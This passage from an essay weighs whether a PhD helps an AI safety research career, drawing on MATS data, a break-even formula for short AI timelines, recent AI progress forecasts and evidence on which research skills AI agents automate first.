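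A PhD could still teach things mentors care about. Everyone in the analysis had already got through a tough selection process, so someone with only a bachelor's degree who beat applicants with PhDs probably had another strength, such as an impressive project. Comparing only the people who got in can hide the advantage of a PhD. The same problem may explain why coding test scores helped predict who got into MATS but not how mentors rated them afterwards.

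MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that, in the two cohorts where reviewers scored applicants' publication records, that score was the best single predictor of whether people published after the programme. PhD admissions committees also favour applicants who have already published, so some of the papers students write during a PhD are ones they would have written elsewhere.

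When MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Even participants may not know why a programme helped them, but a PhD presumably helps through a similar mixture of learning, credentials and contacts.

Employers seem to care a lot about references. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that employers learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from someone they trusted who had, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS has an interest in this conclusion, because its own programme supplies the more useful kind of reference. But some of the organisations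 said that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who only do well under close supervision. A PhD is long enough to show the difference, if someone whose judgment employers trust sees the work.

### Why the effect of a PhD is hard to measure

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many research leads in AI safety have PhDs. Shah may well be right that most do, though the people leading interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Even a complete count wouldn't show how much the PhDs had helped.

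One problem, which Gleave acknowledged, is that PhD programmes may admit people who would have done well anyway. Ziegler got into Stanford, but left and did well without the PhD. If he had stayed and had the same success, people might have credited Stanford.

Employers have also created part of the pattern through their hiring rules. If they only let people with PhDs lead research, every research lead will have one, even if it taught them nothing. DeepMind's old PhD requirement mattered a lot, because the *AI safety researcher career review* counted research roles there and at academic centres as a large fraction of the best positions. Many current leads began their careers under such rules, so a count of how many have PhDs today would partly reflect those rules.

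The personal stories are biased too, but not always in favour of the PhD. Podcasts invite people like Nanda because they are successful. Someone who left a PhD, failed to find a research job and went back to software engineering has less reason to write about it and is unlikely to be interviewed. Reading only about successful dropouts makes leaving look safer than it is.

Researchers could test whether a PhD helps by comparing the last few people admitted from waiting lists with the first few who missed out, and counting how many in each group were leading safety research ten years later. Whether the next person on a list gets a place depends mainly on whether someone above them turns one down, which has little to do with their own ability. The cleanest test would be to toss a coin for people who can't decide whether to accept a PhD offer, but few would agree to this, and the results would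 take most of a decade.

The calculation has to allow for the many people who missed out on a place but would do a PhD elsewhere. Suppose 90% of those offered a place did a PhD, compared with 60% of those who weren't, and the share who became research leads was three percentage points higher in the first group. The offer changed the decision of only 30% of people, so doing a PhD raised those people's chance of becoming a research lead by an estimated 10 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.3). This assumes that getting into the better department made no difference to people who would have done a PhD anyway, which is doubtful.

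A similar study could compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a PhD fellowship. But most of those just below would probably still do a PhD with other funding, so the study would mainly measure the benefits of extra money and freedom.

The cutoff also has to make a real difference to who gets in. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and roughly the top 600 by score could then apply to individual mentors, who made about 120 offers. Mentors almost never chose people from the bottom of the 600, so comparing the 600th applicant with the 601st would show little about the effect of getting in, because neither had much chance of a place. The 63 or so people on the waiting list would be a better group to study.

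Any such study would also need a lot of people. Suppose 30% of similar people become research leads without a PhD and 40% do with one. Even if everyone followed the coin toss, researchers would need about 360 people in each group, or 720 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS had trained only 446 people in its first four years. A study using waiting lists would need thousands, because the offer changes only some people's decisions. Machine learning departments could reach that number by pooling their lists, but most people on them would have no plans to work on safety.

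## How short AI timelines change the calculation

A PhD is a poor choice if it ends too late for the student to use the skills, even if it would make them a much better researcher. A student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish around 2032. Before then, we could see transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world so much that later safety research by humans may matter little. Gleave and colleagues agree that a PhD is unattractive for anyone who expects transformative AI within five years. They think the case for a PhD is much stronger if transformative AI is ten years away, because a new research lead would still have about five years to contribute.

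One commenter objected that people confuse "within ten years" with "in approximately ten years". Transformative AI that comes within ten years might come in nine years or in one. Depending on the exact probabilities, someone who expects it within ten years should start research as soon as possible.

Another commenter replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, they could spend half as long doing research and still contribute more. The tripling is a guess, which the commenter thought plausible because a few pieces of research are worth far more than the rest.

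The wording of a ten-year timeline matters a lot. Suppose a student produces nothing useful during a five-year PhD. If transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years, the student gets five useful years instead of ten, so each year after the PhD has to be twice as valuable to make up for the delay. If it is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years, someone who starts work today gets five useful years on average and someone who does the PhD first gets only 1.25, so each year after the PhD has to be four times as valuable.

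The first commenter also mentioned a half-life of ten years, which means a 50% chance of arrival in the next ten years and, if it hasn't happened by then, another 50% chance in the ten years after that. The later work then only has to be 1.4 times as valuable, because arrival is decades away in many of the possible futures. The commenter was right about the ambiguity, but their own example is fairly favorable to doing a PhD.

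### A break-even calculation

A simple formula illustrates the half-life case, and readers can choose their own inputs. It assumes that training lasts *D* years and that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, with a half-life of *h* years. Work during training is worth a fraction *f* of what the same person would have done outside. The formula solves for *q*, the number of times more valuable their later work must be for training to break even.

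The chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of training is 2^(−D/h). Because the yearly chance never changes, a graduate who gets that far can expect as many useful years ahead as a newcomer can today. If starting work now is worth 1 in total, training first is worth f × (1 − 2^(−D/h)) from the training years, plus q × 2^(−D/h) from the years afterwards. Setting that sum equal to 1 gives:

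q = f + (1 − f) × 2^(D/h)

For a five-year PhD, the break-even values of *q* are:

| Half-life | Work during the PhD is worth nothing (f = 0) | Work during the PhD is worth half as much (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 32 | 16.5 |

The commenter's threefold improvement easily justifies a PhD at a half-life of five years. At three years it falls just short if the student does nothing useful during the PhD, and at one year it falls far short.

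People also learn on the job, so *q* has to compare the PhD graduate with the person they would have become after five years of work. Suppose that person works at a newcomer's level for five years and is twice as good from then on. With a half-life of five years and *f* at zero, the PhD breaks even only if the graduate is 1.5 times as good as the experienced employee, or three times as good as a newcomer.

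The formula also treats a year of research as equally valuable whenever it happens. Early work may be worth more because others can build on it, which would count against a PhD. But a PhD would look better if research becomes more valuable later, when researchers can study the systems that are actually dangerous.

The most doubtful assumption is the constant yearly chance. A student might give even odds to AI progress being fast, with a half-life of one year, or being about to run into serious obstacles, with a half-life of 15. The median arrival date is then about three years away, but the break-even *q* is only about 1.3, compared with 3.2 for a steady half-life of three years. This is because nearly all the student's expected working years are in the slow future, where a PhD uses up relatively few of them. If a year of work in the fast future is worth five times as much, because the problem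 is urgent and few people have time to help, *q* rises to about 1.7. Students using the formula should therefore consider how likely a slow future is and how much they could achieve in a fast one, as well as their median date.

### Current forecasts

Some prominent forecasts of AI progress now have very short timelines. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI companies will be able to do without human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Human research might still have some value then, since humans and AIs together might do better than AIs alone. But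 the group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

If that chance stayed constant, the half-life would be between nine months and just under two years. Even with the longer half-life, five years of pure training would have to make later work more than six times as valuable to be worthwhile.

The forecasters' biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and thought AI probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

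These forecasts also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the three forecasters' timelines had shortened only slightly. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now think AI was providing by November.

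Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than he used to. But in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back progress later on. If so, AI could take over much of the work of AI companies without immediately making everyone else's research irrelevant.

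Much of the argument about timelines concerns how to interpret METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It took the trend to suggest a median of three years to human-level AI, though it expected the growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially.

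The writer Ramez Naam thinks such measurements are badly misleading about real work, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their agents could complete 80% of the time. His estimate for OpenAI is about 12 minutes, whereas extrapolating from benchmarks gives almost 27 hours. He discusses the objection that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. If more than a fifth were, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 80%. Still, a gap this large is a good reason to give the slow future some weight.

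A student who accepts the AI Futures forecast has little reason to start five years of pure training, while one who agrees with Naam could justify it even if it improved their skills only modestly. Someone applying now doesn't have to choose between these views yet, because they can still turn the place down when the PhD is due to start in autumn 2027. By then, most of the year in which the AI Futures team expects a superhuman researcher will have passed.

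### Which research skills AI replaces first

AI is changing what engineers are needed for, which complicates the apparent case for taking an engineering job if timelines are short. In 2025 Nanda predicted that deep engineering skill (navigating a large codebase, designing complicated software and writing code that others can maintain) would be much harder to automate than shallow skill (putting together a quick experiment). He told 80,000 Hours that year that language models were pretty good at junior-level work in a field and quite bad at expert work.

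AI agents have since taken on much more of the engineering. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster with help from one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a small pilot, and the gain could be smaller on messier work without an obvious score.

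OpenAI's data support Nanda's distinction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI has also found agents very good at fixing problems with its research infrastructure. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because attendance had fallen.

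But deep skill may not be safe for long. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents' success on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Some of the increase may be because researchers learned which tasks to delegate. In the same report, the median of 101 people surveyed would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer is discouraging for a graduate who hopes to join as a research contributor and work up. If companies need fewer contributors, the job that a PhD student gives up is worth less, and the PhD looks better by comparison.

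Research taste seems to be holding its value better. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have improved models at coding and mathematics by training them on problems with answers a computer can check. This is harder to do for choosing a research direction, where success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

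OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. It found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced, but this is weak evidence because an important plan can be short. In interviews with the company, its researchers still complained about agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but that agents had helped generate key insights for its successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

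Lifland and colleagues are also less confident in it. In the version of their model that fits METR's estimate for Anthropic, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. They inferred this from the overall speed of progress, so METR's failed evaluation designs are more direct evidence, at least about one kind of judgment.

For now, AI agents probably make good research taste more valuable, because one person can direct far more work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Once agents can choose projects well, the advantage of having good taste could disappear quickly. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, when a student who started a PhD in autumn 2027 would be about six months in.

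### Making a PhD easier to leave

Nanda joked to 80,000 Hours that the most important reason for his success was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD". But he also thinks many students wrongly feel they have to finish. If the point of a PhD is to learn, he sees no reason the best time to leave should be when the university awards the degree. Students can reduce what they stand to lose by raising *f*, shortening *D*, or both.

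Doing safety research from the start raises *f*. As a commenter on Gleave and colleagues' article pointed out, PhD students spend most of their time on research, so a student who works on safety gives up much less than one who is only building skills. At a half-life of three years, raising *f* from zero to 0.5 lowers the break-even *q* from 3.2 to 2.1, and raising it to 0.8 lowers it to 1.4. The first years count most because, at this half-life, there is a 79% chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived after one year but only a 31% chance after five. This counts against the older advice to begin with practice projects and turn to safety later.

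Nanda recommends that students seriously review their other options at least every six months, apply for a few, and be willing to leave for something better, after accounting for the downsides of switching. These reviews make five years the maximum instead of the plan, though they don't change *D* by themselves. For a student who leaves after two years, with *f* at 0.5 and a half-life of three years, the break-even *q* is about 1.3. The student may not improve by even that much, because they also learn less in two years than in five.

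Many programmes let students take a year's leave. A year spent in a safety job counts in full and adds nothing to *D*, although students who return will graduate a year later. Universities differ in how easily they allow this, so applicants should ask before accepting a place.

Leaving for a better post, as Engels did, ends *D* immediately, but the student gives up the doctorate. That matters a lot to someone who wants to be a professor and much less to someone applying to an employer that accepts equivalent experience. A student with two years of published safety research will find it easier to leave for a safety job than one who has spent those years on an unrelated topic, so choosing to work on safety during the PhD both raises *f* and makes *D* easier to shorten.
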